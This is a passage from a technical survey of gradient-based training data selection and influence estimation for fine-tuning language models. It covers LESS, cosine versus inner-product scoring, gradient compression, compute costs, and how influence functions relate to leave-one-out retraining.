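Adam also makes it harder to divide credit among the examples in a batch. Xia and colleagues write that the method used for plain gradient descent also works for Adam, but Wang and colleagues argue that it fails because Adam's update is not a linear function of the gradient. The method does work if $v$ is frozen, because the average of the examples' updates then equals the batch's update. In real Adam, $v$ contains the square of the batch's average gradient, which differs from the average of the examples' squared gradients,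 so the scores add up only approximately.

### Long answers have shorter gradients

The loss averages over the tokens of the answer, so an example's gradient is an average of token gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel, more so in longer answers. Xia and colleagues found that the gradient norm falls as answers get longer in all four datasets in their pool. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern throughout a fine-tuning run of Llama-2-7B on a different instruction dataset.

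Xia and colleagues describe a simple model of this effect. Each token's gradient is a part common to the whole answer, $\mu$, plus independent random noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the expected squared length of the average gradient is

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

If $\mu$ has length 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 15, the gradient has a typical length of 4 for a one-token answer and about 1.07 for a 100-token answer. The noise doesn't change the average inner product, but it spreads out the scores of short answers, and a method that keeps the top 5% selects from the extremes. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent across tokens, because the tokens of an answer are related in meaning.

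Suppose the target gradient has norm 1. A short answer whose gradient has norm 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the target has an inner product of 0.8. A long answer whose gradient has norm 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 has an inner product of 0.6. The short answer therefore scores higher by inner product, even though the long answer has the higher cosine similarity.

To test which measure works better, Xia and colleagues used each one to select 5% of the pool and trained Llama-2-7B on the selected examples. For comparison, randomly selected examples averaged about 105 tokens.

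| Target task | Result, cosine | Result, inner product | Result, random | Average length, cosine | Average length, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 15 | 11 |
| TyDiQA | 56.2 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 44 | 20 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 101 | 19 |

The inner product selected very short examples for all three tasks and did worse than random selection on two of them. Cosine similarity did better than the inner product on every task, by 2.9 to 4.1 points, a much larger effect than that of the Adam correction. Cosine similarity still selected short examples for MMLU, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because MMLU answers are single letters. For BBH, where the answers include written-out reasoning, it selected examples about as long as the pool's average.

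Cosine similarity, however, doesn't estimate the size of the loss change. In the example above, at a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient-descent step on the short answer lowers the target loss by about 0.008, and a step on the long one lowers it by about 0.006. The short answer is better for a single step, but cosine similarity ranks it second. Xia and colleagues don't see the length bias as an error in the estimate. They suggest that, ideally, one would choose individual tokens within each answer, since some help the target and others don't, but this would take far too much computation. They also point out that a model trained only on short answers wouldn't learn to write long ones, which many tasks require.

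Cosine similarity may not remove the effect of length completely. In the simple noise model, it even has a bias in the other direction: noise lengthens a short answer's gradient without bringing it closer to the target, so of two answers with the same useful common part, the longer one tends to have the higher cosine. Momentum, on the other hand, can bring back some of the original bias. When the shared part $s$ is much longer than $c_z$, the cosine is approximately

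$$\cos(\nabla\ell(q;\theta),\,s+c_z)\approx\cos(\nabla\ell(q;\theta),\,s)+\frac{u_\perp\cdot c_z}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

where $u_\perp$ is what remains of the target gradient, scaled to length 1, after removing the part that points along $s$. The last term grows with the length of $c_z$, so a candidate with a long gradient can again get an extreme score.

There is some evidence that length still matters in practice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the size of LESS's influence scores follows answer length. It also describes cosine similarity as a way to stop long answers from dominating, whereas Xia and colleagues found the opposite problem, that short answers dominate. Short answers tend to dominate when the loss is averaged over tokens, but long ones would if it were summed.

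### The checkpoints depend on data not yet chosen

Ideally, a developer would compute the scores at checkpoints from training on the selected subset, but selecting the subset requires the scores. Adam makes this circularity worse because $m$ and $v$ also depend on the data already used in training.

LESS gets around this with warm-up training. Xia and colleagues fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. They save a checkpoint after each epoch, along with Adam's averages, and use these to score the whole pool. If $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that epoch, the final score is

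$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

In practice, Xia and colleagues first compress both vectors by random projection. They weight each checkpoint by the average learning rate over its epoch, because an example could otherwise get a high score just for coming up early in the epoch. The learning rate falls during training, so early checkpoints count for more. In their published code, the four weights are about 0.000017, 0.000013, 0.0000077 and 0.0000026, so the first checkpoint supplies 42% of the total weight and the last 6%.

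They tested the warm-up by changing how much data it used, and in one case how many checkpoints. The results are again averages over the three benchmarks:

| Model used for scoring | Checkpoints | Gradient of training example | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-2-7B | 1 | Plain | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the pool | 1 | Adam | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on 5% | 4 | Adam | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% | 4 | Adam | 49.9 |
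| Warm-up on 100% | 4 | Adam | 50.5 |
| Warm-up on 100% | 4 | Plain | 49.7 |

Selecting data with scores from the untuned model was hardly better than selecting it at random, at 46.2 against 46.0. Adam's averages from pretraining weren't available, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients for these scores, which means the comparison changes the type of gradient as well as the warm-up. But plain gradients reached 49.7 after a full warm-up, so the choice of gradient can't explain most of the gap. The warm-up and the extra checkpoints seem to matter much more. LESS uses only 5% of the data for the warm-up because using 20 times as much added only 1.2 points.

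A likely reason is that gradients change quickly at the start of fine-tuning and then settle. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* measured this directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10,000 instruction examples, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps, and comparing the direction of each example's gradient across checkpoints. The directions often changed substantially in the early steps but soon became stable. This supports a short warm-up, although stable gradients could still be the wrong ones for the data that the developer eventually selects.

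The choice of warm-up data can affect the selection a lot. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six warm-up sets, keeping the pool, the target examples and the formula the same. The 500 highest-scoring examples from each pair of runs overlapped by 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.25 for training on the whole pool. Random warm-up sets may vary less than these six did. Xia and colleagues drew a new random set for each of their three seeds, and their TyDiQA results had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Even so, a LESS score depends on the warm-up run as well as the training example and the target.

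### Later changes to the score

**Scoring again during training.** One way to deal with the circularity is to compute new scores as the model trains. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Dynamic, which selects a new 5% of the pool at the start of each epoch, using normalised Adam scores at the model's current parameters. On four benchmarks, Llama-2-7B averaged 38.0 with Dynamic, 36.3 with LESS and 32.5 with random selection. Dynamic can also show the model different examples in each epoch, whereas LESS repeats the same subset, so the improvement may come partly from this variety.

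*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) avoids computing a gradient for each training example. Because the first-order estimate is symmetric between training and target examples, its method can train on the target examples and measure how the losses on the pool examples change.

Yang and colleagues do something similar in a method they call TACS. They train briefly on the target examples and score each pool example by the relative fall in its loss between the first checkpoint, $\theta_1$, and the last, $\theta_T$:

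$$s(z)=\frac{\ell(z;\theta_1)-\ell(z;\theta_T)}{\ell(z;\theta_1)}$$

An example whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25, and one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.5, although its absolute fall is smaller. Yang and colleagues start from the first checkpoint rather than the untuned model because the model may mostly learn the format of the target examples during its first pass over them. The warm-up no longer depends on the pool, so the developer can use the same checkpoints to score several pools.

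Yang and colleagues also compared the scoring rules mathematically in a simplified linear model. In this model, the inner product is unaffected by any part of a candidate's effect at right angles to the target's, so it doesn't penalise irrelevant content. Cosine similarity does penalise it but doesn't account for the size of the effect. The relative fall in loss is highest when both the direction and the size match the target's. Despite this theoretical advantage, TACS was competitive with LESS but not clearly better in their experiments on language models.

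Cosine similarity removes the bias toward short answers by discarding the gradient's length, but that length can also indicate how much the model still has to learn from an example. *LearnAlign* (2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at problems and longer responses also have shorter gradients. It replaces gradient length with a measure of how much the model can learn from a problem, based on how often the model already solves it, and combines this measure with gradient similarity.

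**Gradient signal-to-noise.** Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, don't compare gradients with a target at all. They train five sets of LoRA matrices on a small model, GPT-2, and measure the length of each example's gradient in every set after the first and second epochs. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average lengths and $V_2$ is the variance between the five sets after the second epoch, the score is

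$$u=\frac{G_1-G_2}{G_1+\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{V_2+\epsilon}$$

The first factor is high if the model learns a lot from the example, and the second is high if the five sets agree. Suppose one example's gradient length falls from 4 to 1, with a variance of 0.5, and another's falls from 4 to 3, with a variance of 0.1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, they score 1.5 and 2.5, so the second example ranks higher because it is more consistent. In 19 of 24 comparisons judged by a language model, models trained on the selected data matched or beat those trained on random data or on data from another filtering method.

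This score may have its own length bias. The first factor doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients, but the variance does. If an example's gradients are all a quarter as long, their variance is a sixteenth as large and the score is about 16 times higher. If long answers have shorter gradients here too, the formula should therefore favour them. The score also doesn't depend on what the developer wants the model to learn, so it measures general usefulness for training and can't replace an influence score when the aim is to improve a particular task.

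## Computing the scores for a large pool, and what it costs

LESS computes a gradient for every example in the pool at four checkpoints, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and stores the results in a table. Scoring the pool for a new target task then takes less than a minute. Building the table takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool for several epochs, so LESS saves computation only if the developer reuses the table for many tasks. Newer methods reduce this computation by computing fewer gradients, using smaller models or scoring examples during training.

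### Compressing the gradients

With Xia and colleagues' settings, LoRA trains 135 million parameters of Llama-2-7B. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 270 MB. Storing a gradient for each of the pool's 270,679 examples at four checkpoints would take about 292 terabytes.

LESS uses random projection to shorten each gradient to 8,192 numbers. To get each number, it multiplies every entry of the gradient by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It uses a different pattern of signs for each of the 8,192 numbers and reuses these patterns for every gradient.

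A small example shows why this preserves inner products on average. The inner product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24. With the signs (+, +), the vectors become 7 and 7, and their product is 49. With (+, −), they become −1 and 1, and their product is −1. The other two patterns flip both signs, which gives the same two products, so the average over all four patterns is (49 − 1)/2 = 24, the original inner product.

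The same argument works for vectors of any length. If $r$ is a random pattern of signs, then for gradients $g$ and $h$,

$$(r\cdot g)(r\cdot h)=\sum_i r_i^2\,g_ih_i+\sum_{i\neq j}r_ir_j\,g_ih_j$$

Each $r_i^2$ is 1, so the first sum is the inner product. Each $r_ir_j$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the second sum is zero on average. A single pattern gives a poor estimate (49 or −1 instead of 24), but averaging over many patterns reduces the error. With $d$ patterns, the estimated cosine similarity of two gradients that have many entries and are nearly at right angles has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 8,192 patterns, the error is about 0.011, regardless of how many entries the original gradients had. Candidates with cosines of 0.20 and 0.30 will almost certainly stay in the right order, but candidates at 0.200 and 0.205 could easily swap places.

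The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As *GraSS* (2025) states it, randomly projecting $n$ vectors to a dimension of order $\log n/\epsilon^2$ very probably preserves all the distances among them to within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) notes that this justification is often only heuristic for influence functions, which place an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. LESS compares the gradients directly, so the lemma fits it better.

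Projecting a LoRA gradient directly also takes about 1.1 trillion additions and subtractions. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* uses a faster transform that needs the same amount of computation no matter how many numbers it keeps, so it can keep 131,072 per gradient.

### The stored table

Xia and colleagues report that LESS's table takes up 17.7 GB, which matches the product of 270,679 examples, 4 checkpoints, 8,192 numbers per example at each checkpoint, and 2 bytes per number.

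To score the pool for a new task, the developer computes the gradients of the target examples at the same four checkpoints, projects them with the same sign patterns and compares them with the table. *Under the Influence* (2026) also stores compressed gradients once and reuses them for every query.

Xia and colleagues also tried smaller projections. They used the whole pool for the warm-up, selected 5% of it and averaged the scores over MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Random selection averaged 46.0.

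| Numbers per gradient | Typical cosine error | Table size | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 2.2 GB | 48.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 4.4 GB | 48.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 8.9 GB | 49.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 17.7 GB | 49.7 |

Even the smallest projection kept about two-thirds of the improvement over random selection. The differences in score between successive sizes are probably too small to trust, because each result comes from one run and the same settings with 8,192 numbers scored 50.5 in the comparison of Adam updates with plain gradients.

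### Counting passes over the pool

On a single A100 GPU, the warm-up took 6 hours, computing the gradients took 48 hours and the selection took under a minute. The gradient time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, so a pool of 5.8 million examples, the largest that Ivison and colleagues used, would need roughly 1,000 hours.

We can compare scoring with training by counting passes over the pool. Computing every example's gradient once takes about as much work as one epoch of training on the whole pool, because training computes the same gradients. LESS's warm-up trains on 5% of the pool for four epochs, which is 0.2 passes. Scoring at four checkpoints takes 4 passes, and training the final model on the selected 5% for four epochs takes another 0.2, for a total of 4.4. Training on the whole pool for four epochs takes 4 passes, so LESS doesn't save any compute for a single task.

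The measured hours are more favourable to LESS. If 0.2 epochs of warm-up took 6 hours, a full epoch would take 30, so the 48 hours of gradient computation equal only 1.6 epochs. It isn't clear why a scoring pass was so much faster than a training epoch, though a short warm-up run may have had proportionally more overhead. LESS takes 60 hours in total for one task, while training on the full pool would take 120 hours for four epochs or 30 for one. Whether LESS saves time depends on how long the developer would otherwise train.

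The warm-up and gradients take 4.2 passes no matter how many tasks reuse the table. For one task, that is 21 times the compute needed to train the final model. Divided among 20 tasks, it is 0.21 passes per task, about the same as training the final model.

### When selection pays for itself

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared selection methods at equal total computation. When they counted only the computation for training, LESS consistently did best. When they also counted the computation for selection, BM25 and a small text-embedding model did better than LESS for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS outperformed them only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that gradient-based selection is worth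 its extra computation when the trained model is about ten times as large as the selecting model.

Researchers also calculated how many tasks would have to share one computation of the gradients before LESS matched or beat the best results available for the same amount of compute. The benchmarks included IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Size of trained model | Tasks needed to match | Tasks needed to beat |
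|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 billion | 10 | 20 |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 5 | 10 |
| BBH | 7 billion | 10 | not given |
| BBH | 13 billion | 5 | 10 |
| IFEval | 7 billion | 5 | 10 |
| IFEval | 13 billion | 2 | 5 |

These break-even points may be too favourable to LESS. Yin and Rush derived its compute partly from the measured hours, and their figure of 8.27 × 10¹⁸ operations equals about 1.8 epochs of training on the pool. Counting passes instead gives 4.2 epochs, and LESS would then need more tasks to break even. But they trained each model for only one epoch. With more epochs, training would make up more of the total compute, and the compute used for selection would matter less.

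The comparison also assumes that computation is the main constraint. A developer who mainly wants the most accurate model might accept a selection method that needs a lot of computation if the selected data gives better results than the whole pool.

### Storing each number in fewer bits

Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *QLESS*, shrink the table by rounding the projected gradients. For a gradient whose largest entry has absolute value $S$, they turn each entry $x$ into a $b$-bit integer:

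$$q=\text{round}\left((2^{b-1}-1)\,\frac{x}{S}\right)$$

With 4 bits, for example, (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (7, −3, 1). With 1 bit the formula would turn every entry into zero, so the 1-bit version presumably keeps only the signs.

After random projection, storing only the sign of each entry can work well. If the angle between two gradients is $\theta$, about $1-\theta/\pi$ of their projected entries have matching signs, so the number of matches can be used to estimate the angle. For gradients nearly at right angles, keeping only the signs raises the typical cosine error from 0.011 to about 0.017. Storing 16-bit numbers in the same space would leave room for only 512 per gradient and give an error of 0.044.

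The 1-bit table takes 1.03 GB instead of 16.54 GB (nearly the same as LESS's 17.7 GB, if a gigabyte here means 2³⁰ bytes). Averaged over the same three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9 with the 1-bit table, 66.2 with the 16-bit table and 64.7 with random selection. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 70.7, 71.3 and 70.4. Rounding seems to do little harm, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviation across seeds on the Llama model was between 1.4 and 2.6 points, about as large as LESS's whole advantage over random selection.

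QLESS doesn't reduce the 48 hours of gradient computation. It seems most useful for much larger pools. For 5.8 million examples, a 16-bit table would take 380 GB and a 1-bit table 24 GB.

### Reusing old gradients

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, describe the compute needed for scoring as the product of the compute per gradient, the number of examples that need one, and the number of times the developer recomputes them. They reduce the number of recomputations.

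The main tests of reusing stored gradients used Qwen3-4B, with a pool of 5,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions. The pool's gradients were stored at step 80 of the warm-up and compared with fresh target gradients at step 120. Across all settings tested, the old gradients gave almost the same ranking as new ones, with rank correlations between 0.952 and 0.991. But the top 10% missed 10% to 22% of the examples that a full recomputation would have selected.

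The examples most likely to enter or leave the top 10% are those already near the top. Su and colleagues therefore recompute gradients only for the 30% of examples with the highest old scores. In all seven settings, this selected the same top 10% as recomputing every gradient, and the gradient stage was 3.5 to 3.6 times faster. Recomputing a random 30% instead recovered only 89% to 92% of that top 10%.

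The first scoring needs a gradient for every example, so the method saves computation only from the second scoring onward. Over four checkpoints, it computes 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4. It works less well if the stored gradients come from early in the warm-up, when gradients are still changing quickly. The developer can detect this problem without computing any more gradients by comparing the old and new scores of the recomputed examples. In the four cases where the method recovered less than 95% of the right subset, the rank correlation between those scores was below 0.65.

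Su and colleagues also trained models on selections that took a fixed share from each source. The method that uses less compute matched 86% to 94% of the full recomputation's choices, and accuracy on GSM8K was 4.3 points lower. Retraining on the same selection with a different seed changed accuracy by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of 4.25 points.

### Computing gradients for only some examples

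*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* computes full gradients for a random sample of 4,096 "landmark" examples from a pool of 200,000. It also gives every example in the pool an embedding that is quick to compute and measures how the output of the model's first four layers would respond to small random changes in the parameters. It then approximates each example's embedding as a weighted combination of landmark embeddings and applies the same weights to the landmarks' scores to estimate the example's score. If an example's embedding is 0.7 times that of landmark A plus 0.3 times that of landmark B, and the landmarks score 0.5 and 0.1, the example's estimated score is 0.38.

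For Llama-2-7B, the reported total is 872 trillion operations, compared with 2,800 trillion for RDS+, the hidden-state method from Ivison and colleagues. A single gradient pass over the whole pool would take 8,400 trillion. These totals count each example as a single token, so only their ratios are meaningful.

The figure of 872 leaves out a warm-up on 10,000 random examples. If the warm-up goes through them once, it adds about 420 trillion operations, which would reduce the speed advantage over RDS+ from 3.2 times to about 2.2. On Llama-2-7B, Influence Distillation gave better results than RDS+ only with more than 2,048 landmarks.

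### Scoring with a smaller model

A developer can also compute gradients with one model and train another on the selected data. Xia and colleagues explain that this should work if the inner products between examples' gradients are roughly the same in both models. Llama-2-13B averaged 54.0 on their three benchmarks when trained on data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients, compared with 53.1 for data selected with its own gradients and 51.1 for random data. Mistral-7B averaged 59.4 whether the data was selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients or its own.

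Much smaller models are less reliable. Xia and colleagues used models from the Pythia family to select data for TyDiQA, with one run for each combination:

| Trained model | Random data | Chosen by Pythia-14M | Chosen by Pythia-410M | Chosen by Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

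Even the 14-million-parameter model has been described as an effective selector within the Pythia family. But its average advantage over random selection across five Pythia models was only 0.9 points, and it gave no improvement for Pythia-6.9B. Llama-2-7B scored four points lower when trained on its selection than when trained on random data.

Developers can also make the small model by compressing the one they want to train. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does this in a way designed to preserve influence scores. For Qwen3-4B, its 1.5-billion-parameter proxy selected better data than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, a proxy required less than half the computation of the full model. The paper also discusses training a small model to predict influence scores directly, but the large model must still score some examples first,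 and the predictions may become outdated as training changes which data is useful.

### Scoring examples during training

Training already computes most of what an influence score needs, so a developer can score examples as the model trains on them. But ordinary training computes only the batch's average gradient, and storing a separate gradient for each example would take far too much memory. A shortcut computes the inner products without forming the per-example gradients.

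Consider a linear layer that multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $b$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Raising the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by a tiny amount raises output $i$ by $a_j$ times that amount, so the derivative for that weight is $b_ia_j$. For a single token, the whole gradient is therefore the outer product $ba^\top$. If a token from another example has input $a'$ and output derivative $b'$, the inner product of the two gradients is

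$$\sum_{i,j} b_i a_j\, b'_i a'_j=\Big(\sum_j a_ja'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_ib'_i\Big)=(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b')$$

For instance, let $a=(1,2)$, $b=(3,1)$, $a'=(2,0)$ and $b'=(1,1)$. The first gradient matrix has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and the second has rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), so their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The shortcut gives the same result, $(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b')$ = 2 × 4 = 8. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the shortcut takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of 16.8 million, and training computes $a$ and $b$ anyway.

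The gradient of an example with many tokens is a sum of outer products, so the shortcut must compare every token of one example with every token of the other. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) argues that the shortcut therefore doesn't always take less compute than forming the gradients directly. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with one target example, the two approaches need about the same number of multiplications when both examples have 2,048 tokens. With eight target examples, the numbers are about the same at only 256 tokens, because the direct approach can combine the targets into one average gradient.

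In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang and colleagues avoid comparing all token pairs by averaging the target examples' gradients first. If $V$ is this average for a layer, a training token's inner product with it is $b\cdot(Va)$. Calculating this doesn't require forming the training example's gradient, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the example's length.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, by Wang and colleagues, introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which uses the shortcut to compute scores at each training step. On GPT-2, the method ran at close to the speed of ordinary training and more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately. For pretraining, *DAiSy* (2026) reports that scoring adds 5.0% to the computation and that updating the target gradient every 200 steps adds another 0.6%.

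*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores to choose examples from each batch before the model takes a step. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that GREATS needed 88% as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning to reach the same final performance, but 96% as much time, because each step took longer.

In-run scoring needs no stored table, and its gradients always come from the model's current parameters. But each new task requires a new run. The model must also process every candidate to score it, so one scan of the pool takes about as much compute as an epoch of training.

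## How the score differs from the effect of removing an example

A gradient inner product estimates how much one training step on an example lowers the target loss. It doesn't estimate how much worse the trained model would be without the example, because the model may learn the same thing from other examples, and later steps may undo what it learned from this one. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removal by also using the curvature of the training loss, but on neural networks their estimates often don't match the result of retraining without the example. A newer method predicts that result well for small removals, but for each target it takes as much computation as several training runs.

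### Three meanings of influence

TracIn estimates how much the steps taken on an example during training lowered the target loss. The leave-one-out effect is the change in target loss when a developer retrains the model without the example. An influence function describes how the trained model would change if the example counted very slightly more or less in the training loss.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples, $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimise it, and $\theta^*_{-z}$ the parameters that minimise it without example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a target $q$ is

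$$\text{LOO}(z,q)=\ell(q;\theta^*_{-z})-\ell(q;\theta^*)$$

A positive value means the target loss is higher without the example, so the example was helpful. Measuring this for every example in Xia and colleagues' pool would take about 270,000 training runs.

An influence function avoids the retraining by treating removal as a large change in the example's weight and working out the effect of a tiny one. The appendix of *Under the Influence* gives the derivation. Add $\epsilon$ times the example's loss to the training loss, and let $\theta^*_\epsilon$ minimise the sum. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

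$$\nabla L(\theta^*_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*_\epsilon)=0$$

If $\epsilon$ rises slightly from zero, the example's gradient enters this sum, and the parameters must move until the change in $\nabla L$ cancels it. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, converts a small move of the parameters into a change in $\nabla L$. The move per unit of $\epsilon$ is therefore $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and multiplying the resulting move by the target's gradient gives

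$$\text{LOO}(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, and the rest of the right-hand side is the influence function. If we replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, only the inner product of the two gradients remains. GradDot, the variant that uses only the last checkpoint, is therefore an influence function without the curvature. TracIn has a different justification, which adds up the effects of training steps and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

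### Curvature can reverse a ranking

Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as a parameter moves. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The target gradient is (1, 1), candidate A has gradient (2, 0) and candidate B has gradient (0, 1). The inner product with the target gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. The influence function also multiplies each candidate's gradient by the inverse Hessian, which scales the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10, so its score is 0.2 for A and 10 for B.

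B scores higher because the rest of the training data barely constrains the second parameter. If the developer removes B, that parameter can change a lot before the loss on the other examples rises much. The loss rises steeply when the first parameter changes, so the other examples keep that parameter near its current value whether or not A is there.

Both rankings can be right, because the effect of a step on A is larger at first but fades sooner. At a learning rate of 0.01, each later step on the whole dataset removes 10% of any displacement of the first parameter (0.01 × 10) but only 0.1% of a displacement of the second. TracIn adds the drop in target loss to A's score when it happens. When the other examples move the parameter back, TracIn lowers their scores.

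Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a recursion that follows both processes through training. If $r_t$ is the displacement that the example has caused by step $t$, then near a minimum and with full-batch gradient descent it simplifies, up to a constant factor and the sign, to

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

After each step, the displacement is what remains of the old displacement plus a new contribution. The table shows the resulting displacement for each of the two candidates, multiplied by the target gradient, assuming that the gradients and curvature stay constant.

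| Steps | A, summed inner products | B, summed inner products | A, effect left at the end | B, effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 0.20 | 10 |

After 10 steps A still has the larger effect, as the inner product predicts. After 100 steps B's effect is larger, but even after 1,000 steps it is well below the influence function's value of 10. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same point about methods that differentiate through the training run, which give examples less influence along directions of low curvature than the inverse Hessian does. These methods can also account for the learning-rate schedule and when the example appeared. Fine-tuning is usually short, so for many examples the true effect probably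 lies between the two scores.

### Exact duplicates

Duplicates show how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose a single weight $w$ starts at 0, and only one fact in the training data affects it. The loss on this fact is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and the target example is the same fact. Small training steps bring $w$ to 1, which lowers the target loss from 0.5 to 0. If the dataset contains several identical copies of the fact, the score divides this drop equally among them.

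| Copies in the dataset | Summed steps, per copy | Effect of a tiny reweighting | Effect of removing one copy | Effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With two copies of the example, removing either one changes nothing because the other still brings the weight to 1. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the model learned the fact only from these two copies. Summing over the training steps gives each copy a score of 0.25, and the two scores add up to the effect of removing both.

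The reweighting column is zero even when there is only one copy, because a fact that counts 10% less still brings the model's weight to 1, just more slowly. The result changes only when the fact doesn't count at all, and a derivative at the current weighting doesn't capture that change. Language models rarely fit their data this completely, so real cases are less extreme.

Leave-one-out is the right measure for deciding whether to delete one particular example. It correctly shows that deleting one copy won't make the model lose the fact, and that a second copy isn't worth paying for. But if a developer deleted every example with a leave-one-out effect of zero, both copies would go and the model would lose the fact. Summed steps are better for finding where a behaviour came from, because they give each copy credit even though the other would make up for its removal. However, they would wrongly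 lead the developer to expect some loss from deleting a single copy.

Near-copies are common in real text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger et al.) reports many almost identical sentences in patent claims and government filings, found in a sample of public-domain and openly licensed documents. The paper keeps only the first occurrence of each exactly repeated sentence before computing scores, partly because assigning credit to duplicates is still unsolved.

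### Why influence functions mispredict retraining

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the resulting gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts, three of which account for most of it.

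A neural network has many minima. Retraining from scratch may end in a different one, whereas the influence function describes small movements around the current one. Training also normally stops before reaching any minimum, so if a researcher removes an example and continues training, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than the removal.

Damping causes the remaining large part of the difference. The Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse, because the loss is completely flat in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the trained parameters then have no unique response to reweighting an example. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. This makes the calculation possible but penalises large changes to the parameters, which real retraining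 doesn't do.

Damping also moves the score towards the plain inner product. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the scores change as follows:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

At a damping of 100, A scores almost twice as high as B, as it does with the inner product. The ranking therefore depends on the damping constant, which researchers often choose for numerical convenience.

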